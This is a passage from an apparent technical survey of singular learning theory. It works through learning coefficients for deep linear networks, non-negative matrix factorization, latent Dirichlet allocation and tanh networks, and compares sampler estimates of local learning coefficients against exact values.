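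To calculate the codimension when C = 0, we can follow the input space through the network. Let ρ_i be the rank of the partial product A_i⋯A₁, with ρ₀ = h₀ and ρ_L = 0. Once the first i − 1 matrices are fixed, A_i acts on a space of dimension ρ_(i−1) and has to reduce it to dimension ρ_i. This imposes (h_i − ρ_i)(ρ_(i−1) − ρ_i) conditions on A_i. The parameters with a given sequence of ranks therefore have codimension

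Σ (h_i − ρ_i)(ρ_(i−1) − ρ_i), summed over i = 1, …, L,

and the codimension of the whole set is the smallest value over all non-increasing sequences of ranks.

Now suppose that every layer has width w. Let s_i = ρ_(i−1) − ρ_i be the rank lost at the i-th matrix. The losses add up to w, and h_i − ρ_i is the total lost so far, so the sum simplifies to

½(w² + s₁² + … + s_L²).

With one matrix, all w dimensions must disappear at once, and the codimension is w². More matrices can share the loss, and the sum of squares is smallest when they share it as evenly as possible. For w = 4, this gives:

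| L | Rank lost at each matrix, in some order | λ | m | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 6 | 1 | 16 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 1 | 5.5 | 3 | 24 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 | 32 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 5 | 40 |

Once L reaches w, the best arrangement is for w of the matrices to lose one dimension each and for the others to lose none. The sum of squares is then w, the codimension is w(w + 1)/2, and

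λ = w(w + 1)/4.

Adding more layers does not change λ from this value. Aoyagi's formula gives the same result, since S = w(L + 1), ℓ = L and a = w for L ≥ w. But the multiplicity m = w(L − w) + 1 continues to increase with L.

The free energy expansion becomes less reliable at a given sample size as the multiplicity m rises. For w = 4 and L = 10, m is 25. At n = 1000, λ log n is 34.5 and (m − 1) log log n is 46.4, so subtracting the second term from the first gives a negative penalty. The expected penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative, so the bounded term that the expansion leaves out must be large for this network.

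Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also count the largest pieces of the set, and this count can differ from m. With equal widths, it is the number of ways to assign the best losses to the matrices. For w = 4, the count equals m at L = 3 (both are 3) and at L = 5 (both are 5), but at L = 6 the count is 15 and m is 9.

For a general analytic K, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ, as in the earlier example K = a²b⁴. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call deep linear networks "mildly singular" because their λ always equals this bound. The pieces intersect, but their intersections affect only m.

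### The order of the widths

Permuting the widths does not change the codimension of the set of matrix tuples with product zero. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call this surprising because a permutation can change the number of parameters, the number of pieces and the codimensions of the smaller pieces. Their proof uses equivariant cohomology, a topological tool for spaces with symmetries. They expect an elementary proof exists but do not give one.

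The network in the previous section with ten inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has 24 parameters and λ = 2 when C = 0. A network with two inputs, ten hidden units and two outputs has 40 parameters, and λ is still 2. When C has rank r > 0, reordering the widths still leaves λ₀ unchanged, but the term r(h₀ + h_L − r)/2 depends on which widths are at the ends. With r = 1, λ is 6 for the network with ten inputs and 2 for the one with ten hidden units.

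The invariance also implies that inserting a hidden layer never raises λ, because we can permute the widths and treat the new layer as the last one. If a product of matrices is zero, it stays zero after multiplication by one more matrix, so the codimension cannot increase. For r > 0, the same argument applies to the excess widths.

### What a lower coefficient says about depth

Aoyagi writes that learning coefficients give theoretical insight into how efficiently models learn, and that the values for deep linear networks help to explain double descent. These values show a benefit of depth in a limited sense. For w = 4 and C = 0, the expected Bayesian error at n = 1000 falls from about 0.008 with one matrix to 0.005 with four, even though the parameter count quadruples. Estimating the error from the parameter count would give 0.032 for the deeper network.

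The benefit depends on the true map. These are the values of λ for networks of width 4:

| r | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Depth has no effect on λ when the true map has rank 3 or 4. Even for r = 0, depth reduces λ to no less than (w + 1)/(2w) times its one-matrix value, or about half in a wide network. At width 100, λ is 5000 with one matrix, 3750 with two and 2525 with a hundred or more, so adding the second matrix gives about half of the possible reduction.

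The reduction comes from the prior. A flat prior on the separate matrices induces a prior on their product C that places extra mass near low-rank matrices, and more so as layers are added. The likelihood depends only on C, so Bayesian linear regression with this induced prior would make exactly the same predictions. Depth in a linear network therefore amounts to a preference for low-rank maps, which helps when the true map has low rank.

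This preference is also relative to the model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate the point with a regression model that has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x).

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. If f₁ is the true function, K grows quadratically near w = 1, so λ = 1/2. If f₂ is the true function, K grows like w¹⁶ near w = 0, so λ = 1/16. λ is lower for the more complicated function, so a low λ does not by itself mean that the network has learned something simple.

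The formula λ/n also requires averaging over the posterior, whereas stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network, ends at a single parameter. Lau and colleagues suspect that low coefficients influence where SGD ends, but note that this has been proved only for Bayesian learning. The coefficients of linear networks also don't account for the new functions that depth makes available in a nonlinear network.

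The connection with double descent is weaker still. The term usually refers to a test error that falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the model grows. When the network contains the true map, λ never rises with added layers, and with added hidden units it rises and then levels off. These values are consistent with Aoyagi's description of double descent, in which training and generalization error fall together, but they have no peak and so do not explain the rise in test error between the two descents.

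Lau and colleagues plot λ for randomly drawn networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and widths between 100 and 2000, and λ falls as the number of layers grows. Part of the fall comes from how they draw the networks. They choose the true rank at random between zero and the smallest width, which tends to be lower in networks with more layers. The true maps of deeper networks therefore tend to have lower rank, which lowers λ even without any effect of depth.

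### Biases and a softmax output

In 2025, Aoyagi added a bias vector to every layer. This increases λ by h_L/2, where h_L is the number of outputs, and leaves m unchanged. The same paper also extends the theory to ReLU units.

The hidden biases do not add to λ because they reach the output only through one constant vector, which is the output bias plus each hidden bias multiplied by the matrices above it. We can use this vector as a coordinate in place of the output bias. K is then equivalent to ‖A_L⋯A₁ − C‖² plus the squared distance of the constant vector from its true value. The two parts share no coordinates, so their coefficients add, and the h_L entries of the constant vector contribute ½ each. For example, a network with five matrices of width 4 has 20 biases, which raise d/2 by 10 but λ by 2.

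Aoyagi also extends the results to networks with a softmax output, which turns the outputs into class probabilities. For a linear network, we can derive the change directly. Adding the same number to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between outputs matter. If we subtract the last row of A_L from its other rows, the last row no longer affects the probabilities. With bounded inputs and parameters, K is equivalent to the mean squared error in the h_L − 1 differences. The formula for λ therefore applies with h_L − 1 in place of h_L, and with r as the rank of the map from the inputs to these differences.

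For five matrices of width 4 and r = 0, a softmax output lowers λ from 5 to 4.5. The biases then add 3/2 instead of 2, for a total of 6 instead of 7. With a single matrix and no biases, the same rule gives h₀(h_L − 1)/2, the regular value for multinomial logistic regression.

### Testing estimates against the exact values

Exact coefficients for networks with millions of parameters make it possible to check numerical estimates at that scale. Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient at a parameter w* by

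λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)),

where L_n is the average loss on the data. The average is over parameters w drawn from a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. A Gaussian factor centred at w* keeps the draws nearby. The formula is easiest to understand with K in place of the excess loss. The volume of the region K < t grows roughly like t^λ, so under the weight exp(−nK/log n) the average of nK/log n is close to λ.

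Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) generates the samples. Each step moves the parameters along a gradient computed from a small batch of data and adds Gaussian noise. Using a small batch avoids a pass through the whole dataset at every step, but loses the theoretical guarantee that the samples follow the intended distribution.

The test covers six ranges of network size. For each network, Lau and colleagues drew the number of matrices, the widths and the true weights at random. With probability one half, they also reduced the rank of each matrix to a random value. They generated data from the network, ran the sampler and kept the last tenth of its steps.

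| Parameters, about | Matrices | Widths | n | Sampling steps | Reported runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10 thousand | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 thousand | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 54 |

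The estimates are close to Aoyagi's values across the whole range. They remain close when w* is set to a parameter that SGD found after 50,000 training steps, rather than to the true parameter. The largest networks have fewer runs, partly because computing resources were limited and partly because some sampling chains diverged.

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, report the same kind of test on networks with up to 100 million parameters. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units each, they also compare SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset and corrects its numerical errors. The two samplers give nearly identical estimates for sample sizes from 100 to 100,000. No exact value is known for that network, so the agreement shows only that small batches add little error.

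The comparison with Aoyagi's values is imperfect because the estimates are local coefficients at random true parameters, while the formula gives the smallest coefficient over all true parameters. For two 4×4 matrices, suppose that A₁ is invertible and A₂ has rank 2. Near this point, the true parameters satisfy A₂ = CA₁⁻¹, so they form a smooth set of codimension 16 and the local coefficient is 8. The formula with r = 2 gives 7.5, so an estimator that matched it exactly would be 6% too low at this parameter. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much the coefficient varies among true parameters, though they do not expect large differences.

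The step size matters most for accuracy. If it is too small, the sampler does not explore the neighbourhood in the available time and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the numbers overflow. Estimates can be negative when the sampler finds a region with lower loss than its starting point. A stronger Gaussian factor prevents this, but one that is too strong hides the shape of the loss. Larger networks generally need smaller steps and therefore longer runs, and Lau and colleagues had to choose these settings separately for each size.

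### Coefficients away from the minimum

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) remove this weakness by calculating the exact local coefficient at each parameter they test. They build on the codimension results of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi and use networks whose layers all have the same width.

The local coefficient is half the codimension of the largest piece of the set of true parameters that passes through the point. The pieces can be found by listing the ranks of all products of consecutive matrices. Changing the basis in any layer leaves these ranks and the coefficient unchanged. A small movement of the parameters can raise a rank but cannot lower it, so each piece through a point corresponds to a list of ranks that are at least as high as those at the point and cannot be raised further within the set of true parameters.

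For two 4×4 matrices with product zero, the local coefficient is 6 where both matrices have rank 2, 6.5 where one has rank 1 and the other rank 3, and 8 where one is zero and the other invertible. The closures of these sets meet where both matrices are zero, and the coefficient there is also 6. For any number of layers of equal width, the coefficient is smallest where every matrix and every product of consecutive matrices has rank r. Hitchcock and Hoogland call such parameters special and use Aoyagi's formula for them.

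At other parameters, called generic, a computer has to find the pieces by solving a series of integer optimization problems. The number of pieces grows quickly with width and depth, so the generic tests stop at about 10,000 parameters, with 2 to 5 matrices and widths from 5 to 50. The special tests use networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, with up to 40 matrices and widths up to 3000. Every test uses a dataset of a million observations and 50,000 sampler steps, of which only the last 5,000 count. There are 100 learning problems.

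The benchmark compares five samplers: plain SGLD, two versions that adapt the step size to each parameter (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that add momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT). At special parameters, every sampler has an average error near zero for some step size. For plain SGLD, however, a large share of runs diverge at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers are accurate over a wider range, and their estimates vary less. They also rank networks by coefficient correctly more often, which matters to researchers who track changes during training. Their advantage is less clear at 100,000 parameters, and narrower at 100 million than at 10 million.

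The small networks give a different ranking. SGLD is accurate at generic parameters but consistently underestimates the coefficient at special ones. The adaptive samplers systematically overestimate it at generic parameters, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. SGHMC and SGNHT perform best over both kinds of parameter. It is unknown whether this ranking holds at generic parameters in large networks, because the exact values there require too much computation.

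Existing theory does not explain why any of these samplers works. Proofs that SGLD converges usually assume that the gradient of the log posterior grows at most linearly with distance. The loss of a linear network with L matrices is a polynomial of degree 2L, so this assumption fails whenever L exceeds 1. Without a guarantee, users need a way to tell when a run has gone wrong. When its step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD produces estimates far above d/2, the largest possible learning coefficient, or stops with a numerical error. Plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong estimate.

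Hitchcock and Hoogland also warn against extrapolating from deep linear networks to other models. In these networks λ is always half the codimension, so the benchmark never tests a sampler on cases where flatter growth of K makes λ smaller than that.

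## Non-negative matrix factorization and topic models

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates an M×N matrix by a product AB, where A has size M×H, B has size H×N, and neither has negative entries. The product is a sum of H components, each a column of A times the corresponding row of B. If the rows of the original matrix are items in a shop and its columns are customers, a column of A may describe a typical basket, and B gives how much of each basket every customer buys.

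The data are n matrices, for example one per day, each equal to AB plus noise. The true distribution has a fixed non-negative matrix C of rank r in place of AB. With normal noise, K is equivalent to ‖AB − C‖², and Hayashi and Watanabe prove the same for Poisson and exponential data when the entries of AB stay positive. The model therefore differs from reduced-rank regression only in its domain. If the prior is bounded, restricting the domain never lowers the coefficient, so λ is at least the reduced-rank value for the same M, N, H and r.

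The non-negative rank H0 is the smallest number of components that gives C exactly. It lies between r and the smaller of M and N, and it equals r if M or N is at most 3. Hayashi and Watanabe show that H0 and r can differ, using the 4×4 matrix with rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

The rank of this matrix is 3, because the first and last rows add up to the same vector as the middle two. A component cannot be positive where C is zero, since the other components are non-negative and cannot cancel it. No two rows have ones in the same two columns, so each component covers at most two of the eight ones, and therefore H0 = 4.

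### A true matrix of zero

When C = 0, the true parameters of reduced-rank regression include pairs such as A = (1, 1; 1, 1) and B = (1, 1; −1, −1), whose two components cancel. In non-negative matrix factorization, components have no negative entries to cancel the positive ones, so each component must be zero.

Hayashi and Watanabe turn this into an exact value with one inequality. For non-negative numbers x₁, …, x_H,

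x₁² + … + x_H² ≤ (x₁ + … + x_H)² ≤ H(x₁² + … + x_H²).

Applied to each entry of AB, it shows that K is equivalent to the sum of ‖a_k‖²‖b_k‖² over the components, where a_k is a column of A and b_k a row of B. Each term has coefficient min(M, N)/2. The terms share no coordinates, so

λ = H·min(M, N)/2.

For M = N = H = 2 this is 2, compared with 3/2 in reduced-rank regression. For M = N = H = 3 it is 9/2, compared with 7/2.

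The multiplicity m also changes. When M = N, each term has multiplicity 2, so m = H + 1. In the 2×2 case, m is 3 with the constraint and 1 without it. The constraint therefore adds ½ log n to the penalty but also subtracts 2 log log n through the larger m. Ignoring bounded terms, the addition exceeds the subtraction only above about 5,500 observations.

### Upper bounds for a positive true matrix

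For other true matrices, the published bounds assume that C has a factorization with H0 components whose entries are all strictly positive, and that the prior is positive and bounded at the true parameters. The proofs split the H components into two groups, with H0 components reproducing C and the other H − H0 equal to zero. The squared error is at most twice the sum of the two groups' errors, and the groups share no parameters, so the sum of their coefficients is an upper bound on λ.

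The redundant components contribute (H − H0)·min(M, N)/2 to every bound. Hayashi and Watanabe published the first bound in 2016 and lowered the contribution of the other H0 components in 2017. *Singularities of Non-negative Matrix Factorization and their application to Bayesian inference* (Hayashi, Maeda and Esaki, 2026) lowered it again.

| Year | Contribution of the H0 components | Value for M = N = 4, H0 = 3 |
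|---|---|---|
| 2016 | H0(M + N − 1)/2 | 10.5 |
| 2017 | [H0(M + N − 2) + δ]/2, with δ = 1 for odd H0 and 0 for even H0 | 9.5 |
| 2026 | H0(M + N − H0)/2 | 7.5 |

The 2016 proof fits every component separately. One component has M + N parameters, but multiplying its column by a number and dividing its row by the same number changes nothing, so M + N − 1 conditions remain. The 2017 formula has the value for components fitted in pairs, with one left over if H0 is odd. The 2026 proof treats all H0 together and obtains

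λ ≤ ½[(H − H0)·min(M, N) + H0(M + N − H0)].

This bound is lower than the 2017 bound by (H0 − 1)²/2 for odd H0 and by H0(H0 − 2)/2 for even H0. The two bounds are equal when H0 is 1 or 2. For H0 = 3 the difference is 2, which lowers the bound on the penalty by about 14 at n = 1000.

### The normal form behind the 2026 bound

Hayashi and colleagues begin with H = H0 and a true parameter (A₀, B₀) in the interior of the domain. Let a and b be the ranks of A₀ and B₀. Small changes dA and dB alter the product by dA·B₀ + A₀·dB, plus smaller terms. In suitable bases, this linear part can take any value outside an (M − a)×(N − b) block in the lower-right corner, and it is zero inside the block. The

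R = MN − (M − a)(N − b)

entries of AB − C outside the block can therefore serve as coordinates z.

Where z = 0, the remaining block equals a product XY, where X has size (M − a)×c, Y has size c×(N − b), and c = H0 − a − b + r. The entries of X and Y can also serve as coordinates, so K is equivalent to ‖z‖² + ‖XY‖². The first term contributes R/2 to the learning coefficient, and the reduced-rank theorem gives the contribution of the second. Hayashi and colleagues check each case of that theorem and find the total never exceeds H0(M + N − H0)/2.

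If H0 = r, both factors must have rank r. Then c = 0, the product XY disappears, and the bound becomes exact:

λ = r(M + N − r)/2.

The coordinates z, X and Y cover a full neighbourhood only if every entry of A and B can both increase and decrease. This is impossible when the true matrix contains a zero, because at least one factor must then have a zero entry. A positive matrix can also fail this condition if each of its factorizations with H0 components contains a zero.

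The assumption matters for the 2×2 identity matrix. With H = 2 and normal noise, every true parameter is A = B = I up to the order and scale of the components. Let x be the upper-right entry of A and p that of B. Near A = B = I, the upper-right entry of AB is approximately x + p. Since x and p can't be negative, (x + p)² is equivalent to x² + p². The lower-left entry of AB gives two more squares, and each diagonal entry gives one. The six squares make λ = 3, while the 2026 formula would give 2. Without the constraint, x and p could cancel, and λ would be 2.

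### Redundant components can cancel again

Hayashi and colleagues leave the exact value of the learning coefficient open for H > H0, but when H0 = r, their positivity assumption and the reduced-rank lower bound together determine it.

Suppose C = A₀B₀, where A₀ and B₀ are strictly positive factors with r components. Given matrices s and t with positive entries, we can add new columns A₀s to A₀ and new rows tB₀ to B₀, and replace the original rows B₀ with B₀ − stB₀. The product is still C, because the new components add A₀stB₀ and the old ones lose the same amount. All entries remain positive if s and t are small enough.

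At this parameter both factors still have rank r. No constraint is active nearby, so the local coefficient is the same as in reduced-rank regression. An invertible change of basis moves the parameter to one where the redundant components are zero, which is where reduced-rank regression has its lowest coefficient, so λ and m equal the reduced-rank values. For M = N = 4, H = 2 and a positive C of rank 1, λ = 5 and m = 2, while the 2026 bound on λ is 5.5.

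Non-negativity therefore raises λ only when it forces the relevant true parameters onto the boundary of the domain. When C is zero or the identity, nothing can decrease to offset an increase elsewhere, whereas if C has strictly positive factors, the existing components can shrink to offset new ones.

Hayashi and Watanabe conjectured in 2017 that λ equals the reduced-rank value if H0 = r and is larger if H0 > r. Hayashi and colleagues prove the first part for H = H0, but show that the second part can fail. Adding a small positive number to every entry of the 4×4 matrix above gives a counterexample. The rank remains 3 and the non-negative rank 4, and the new matrix has a strictly positive factorization with four components. For H = 4, the 2026 bound and the reduced-rank value are both 8, so λ = 8.

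### Gamma priors

Bayesian NMF often uses gamma priors because they are convenient for Poisson data. Near zero, the prior density of an entry is proportional to the entry raised to the power φ_A − 1 for A and φ_B − 1 for B, where φ_A and φ_B are the shape parameters. These parameters therefore affect the penalty for setting a component to zero.

For a component whose column of A is zero, the M powers in the prior change the ratio from M/2 to Mφ_A/2. *Variational Approximation Error in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Hayashi, 2018) proves that λ is exactly H·min(Mφ_A, Nφ_B)/2 when C = 0. For a positive C, min(Mφ_A, Nφ_B) replaces min(M, N) in the 2016 bound, and Hayashi and colleagues make the same replacement in their own bound.

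The gamma density is positive and finite at the true parameters whose entries are all positive. So if H0 = r, λ is at most the reduced-rank value, whatever the shape parameters. If both shape parameters are at least 1, the density is also bounded, and λ equals that value.

This second bound helps explain Hayashi's simulations with M = N = 4, H = 2 and H0 = 1. He estimated λ by drawing parameters from the posterior with Gibbs sampling, and averaged 20 simulations for each shape φ = φ_A = φ_B. The table shows the results at n = 1000. Its last column applies to variational inference.

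| φ | Hayashi's bound | Smaller of this bound and 5 | Estimate of λ | Variational coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 3.73 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.15 | 8 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.54 | 8 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5 | 4.79 | 8 |

Hayashi notes that his bound looks less tight at φ = 2, and conjectures from the estimates that λ increases with the shape φ. But λ is already exactly 5 at φ = 1 and cannot increase for larger φ. The estimates for φ = 1 and 2 are below 5. Part of the difference comes from the multiplicity of 2, which lowers the expected estimate by about 1/log n, or 0.14. The rest suggests that the simulations had not reached the asymptotic regime.

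### The error of variational approximations

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution in which A and B are independent. It is faster than sampling, but its free energy is too high by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximation to the true posterior. Kohjima and Watanabe showed that this variational free energy has its own coefficient of log n:

λ_vb = (H − H0)(Mφ_A + Nφ_B) + H0(M + N)/2 if Mφ_A + Nφ_B < (M + N)/2,
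λ_vb = H(M + N)/2 otherwise.

The second value is d/2, so with larger shape parameters the variational penalty is as high as in BIC. The approximation error grows like (λ_vb − λ) log n, so Hayashi uses his upper bound on λ to get a lower bound on the error. For φ = 1 in the table, his bound gives an error of at least 2.5 log n, and the exact value λ = 5 gives 3 log n, about 21 at n = 1000.

The 2026 result strengthens this lower bound on the coefficient of the error. When H = H0, the bound rises from H0/2 to H0²/2, or from 1.5 to 4.5 for three components.

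The error also distorts the choice of H. For 4×4 matrices with H0 = 1 and φ = 1, adding a redundant component raises λ from 3.5 to 5 but λ_vb from 4 to 8. Comparing variational free energies therefore penalizes the extra component too heavily. Hayashi proposes subtracting his lower bound on the error from the variational free energy. This correction depends on the unknown H0, so he suggests considering each possible value, as the singular BIC does. He also cautions that λ_vb/n does not give the prediction error of variational inference, because the link between free energy and generalization error holds only for the exact posterior.

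### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is a topic model that describes N documents with a vocabulary of M words through H topics. A topic is a probability distribution over the words, and each document mixes the topics in its own proportions. If the columns of A are the topics and the columns of B are the documents' proportions, then entry (i, j) of AB is the probability of word i in document j. Every column of A and B sums to 1, so the model has d = (M − 1)H + (H − 1)N parameters. The sample size n is the total number of words in all documents.

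Hayashi and Watanabe (2017), in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error in Topic Model and Stochastic Matrix Factorization*, gave an upper bound on λ for this model. *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, by Hayashi alone, replaced it with an exact value. If r is the rank of the true matrix C of word probabilities, then

λ = [r(M + N − r) − N]/2 + λ₀.

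Here λ₀ is the coefficient of reduced-rank regression with sizes M − r, N − r and H − r when the true matrix is zero, and m is its multiplicity. If any of these sizes is zero, λ₀ = 0 and m = 1. Equivalently, λ is N/2 less than the reduced-rank regression value for M, N, H and r, because the N column sums of AB are fixed at 1 in LDA but free in reduced-rank regression.

The proof removes the constraints in three steps:

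1. The columns of AB and C have the same sums, so the last row of AB − C is minus the sum of the others. By the ideal rule, we can discard it.
2. The remaining M − 1 entries in the first column of AB − C can serve as coordinates in place of the last topic. They contribute (M − 1)/2.
3. Subtracting the first column from the others leaves a product of two matrices. One contains the differences between each topic and the last topic, and the other the differences between each document's proportions and those of the first document.

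The second matrix product has sizes M − 1, N − 1 and H − 1, and its true value has rank r − 1. Differences between probabilities can be negative, so their products can cancel and the reduced-rank theorem applies.

Consider three words, three documents and two topics, and suppose that all the documents have the same true word distribution, so r = 1. The steps above make K equivalent to

x₁² + x₂² + (u₁² + u₂²)(v₂² + v₃²).

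The coordinates x₁ and x₂ are the errors in two of the first document's word probabilities. The u's are the differences between the two topics, and the v's are the differences between the other documents' proportions and those of the first. Either the topics must coincide or all the documents must use the same proportions. The two squares contribute 1 to λ, and the product has coefficient 1 and multiplicity 2, so λ = 2 and m = 2, while d/2 = 3.5. At n = 1000 the penalty is about 11.9, compared with 24.2 from the parameter count. If the documents really mix two different topics in different proportions, r = 2 and λ rises to 2.5, with m = 1.

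*The Exact Asymptotic Form* also reports simulations with 10 words, 5 documents, a true matrix of rank 2 and n = 1000. The estimates are averages over 100 simulations.

| Topics H | λ | Estimate | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5 | 10.79 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 12.25 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 13.57 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 14.80 | 32.5 |

Each added topic raises λ by 1.5 and d/2 by 7, so selecting by BIC tends to give too few topics. When there are redundant topics, the simulation estimates are clearly closer to λ than to d/2. Hayashi points out that every estimate is within one standard deviation of λ, but that standard deviation, about 0.9 to 1.1, measures the spread of single simulations. The standard error of an average over 100 simulations is about a tenth of that, so the difference of 0.29 at H = 2 is probably a real effect of the finite sample.

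Using the single parameter with the highest posterior density gives worse predictions than averaging over the posterior. By a general result of Watanabe's, the expected error of the single-parameter prediction is μ/n, where μ is greater than d/2. With five topics, μ is therefore more than twice λ.

The exact result assumes a prior that is positive and bounded at the true parameters, such as a uniform distribution over topics and proportions. Replacing K with the squared error also requires every word to have positive probability in every document. Hayashi leaves non-uniform Dirichlet priors open. Dirichlet parameters below 1 are a common choice when each document should use only a few topics, but they make the prior density diverge where a probability is zero. As with gamma priors of small shape, this could lower λ.

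## Networks with tanh and other smooth units

If we put an activation function σ between the two matrices of reduced-rank regression, we get the usual neural network with one hidden layer:

y = Aσ(Bx) + noise.

As before, B is H×N, A is M×H, the noise is standard normal and d = H(M + N). The function σ acts on each hidden unit separately, and there are no biases. This section covers functions σ that have a convergent Taylor series around every point and satisfy σ(0) = 0. Examples are tanh and swish, which is x/(1 + e^(−x)).

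The only symmetries of a tanh network are reordering its units and reversing the signs of all the weights of one unit, so it has much less freedom than the invertible matrix G gives a linear network. If the true distribution requires all H units, λ is therefore d/2 under mild conditions, and it is lower only when some units are redundant.

### Sums of powers

Suppose that the network has one input and one output and that the true function is zero. With output weights a_i and input weights b_i, the network computes

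Σ_i a_i σ(b_i x) = Σ_s [σ^(s)(0)/s!] g_s x^s, where g_s = a₁b₁^s + … + a_H b_H^s.

The output is zero for every x exactly when g_s = 0 for each order s at which σ has a non-zero derivative at 0. If the inputs have positive density near zero, K is equivalent to the sum of the squares of these g_s. The size of a non-zero derivative has no effect on λ, so only the list of orders matters:

| Activation function | Orders with a non-zero derivative at 0 |
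|---|---|
| exp(x) − 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, … |
| swish, and GELU (x times the normal distribution function) | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, … |
| tanh, sin, arctan | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, … |

For tanh, the first H sums are enough. The numbers b₁², …, b_H² are the roots of a polynomial of degree H, so b_i^(2H+1) is a combination of b_i, b_i³, …, b_i^(2H−1) with the same coefficients for every unit. Hence g_(2H+1) and all later sums are combinations of the first H sums, and the ideal rule lets us drop all but those H.

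A Vandermonde matrix is a matrix whose rows list the powers of different numbers. The sums g_s are the entries of A times such a matrix, so Aoyagi calls the singularities of K Vandermonde matrix-type singularities. These singularities also occur in mixtures of normal or binomial distributions. With several inputs and outputs, there is one sum for each pair of an output and a monomial in the inputs. For two inputs, the third-order monomials are x₁³, x₁²x₂, x₁x₂² and x₂³.

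Watanabe's papers of 2001 linked the generalization error of such networks to the pole that defines λ, but at first researchers had only upper bounds on λ. Aoyagi and Watanabe then solved the case of one input and one output, and in 2009 Aoyagi found the exact value for one input and any number of outputs. She published upper bounds for several inputs in 2010 and further bounds in 2013. *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection* (Aoyagi, 2019) gives exact values for up to four hidden units when the true function is zero. No known exact formula covers all network sizes.

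### Tanh with one input and one output

When the true function is zero, Aoyagi's formula for one input and one output becomes

λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2), where k is the integer part of √H.

The multiplicity m is 2 if H is a perfect square and 1 otherwise.

| H | k | λ | m | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 3/2 | 2 | 9 |
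| 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 |

When H is a perfect square, λ is exactly √H/2, so doubling λ takes four times as many hidden units. Between consecutive perfect squares, λ rises in equal steps. In a linear network with one input and one output, λ stays at 1/2 for any H because only one sum is constrained. A tanh network can represent more functions as H grows, so its λ keeps rising.

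We can derive the formula by asking how small the input weights should be. Write b_i = tβ_i, where t is the largest of the absolute values |b_i|. This is a blow-up of the set where all input weights are zero, and its Jacobian is t^(H−1). The sums become g_s = t^s c_s, with c_s = Σ a_i β_i^s. If the β_i are non-zero and differ in absolute value, the Vandermonde matrix of their odd powers is invertible, and c₁, c₃, …, c_(2H−1) can replace the output weights as coordinates. K is then equivalent to

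t²c₁² + t⁶c₃² + t¹⁰c₅² + …, with H terms.

Now consider the region K < ε. If t is about ε^(θ/2), then c_s must be smaller than about ε^((1−sθ)/2), which is a restriction only when sθ < 1. The parameters at this scale therefore have a volume of about ε^E, where

E = ½[Hθ + Σ max(0, 1 − sθ)], summed over s = 1, 3, …, 2H − 1.

The smallest E gives λ. At θ = 0, the input weights are unrestricted and all H combinations of output weights have to vanish, so E = H/2. At θ = 1, the input weights are so small that the output weights can take any values, and again E = H/2. E is much smaller at intermediate values of θ, because moderately small input weights make the high-order sums negligible and the output weights have to cancel only the first few.

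Between θ = 1/(2k + 1) and θ = 1/(2k − 1), k sums still restrict the output weights. The slope of E on this interval is (H − k²)/2, because the first k odd numbers add up to k². The slope changes sign at k ≈ √H, so the minimum is at θ = 1/(2k + 1), where k is the integer part of √H. Substituting this θ gives the formula. If H = k², the slope is zero over the whole interval, so every scale in it contributes equally, which produces the extra logarithm that makes m = 2.

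The derivation leaves out input weights for which the Vandermonde matrix is not invertible, as when two units have equal weights, so by itself it proves only an upper bound on the learning coefficient. Aoyagi's recursive blow-ups cover the remaining cases, and none of them gives a smaller value.

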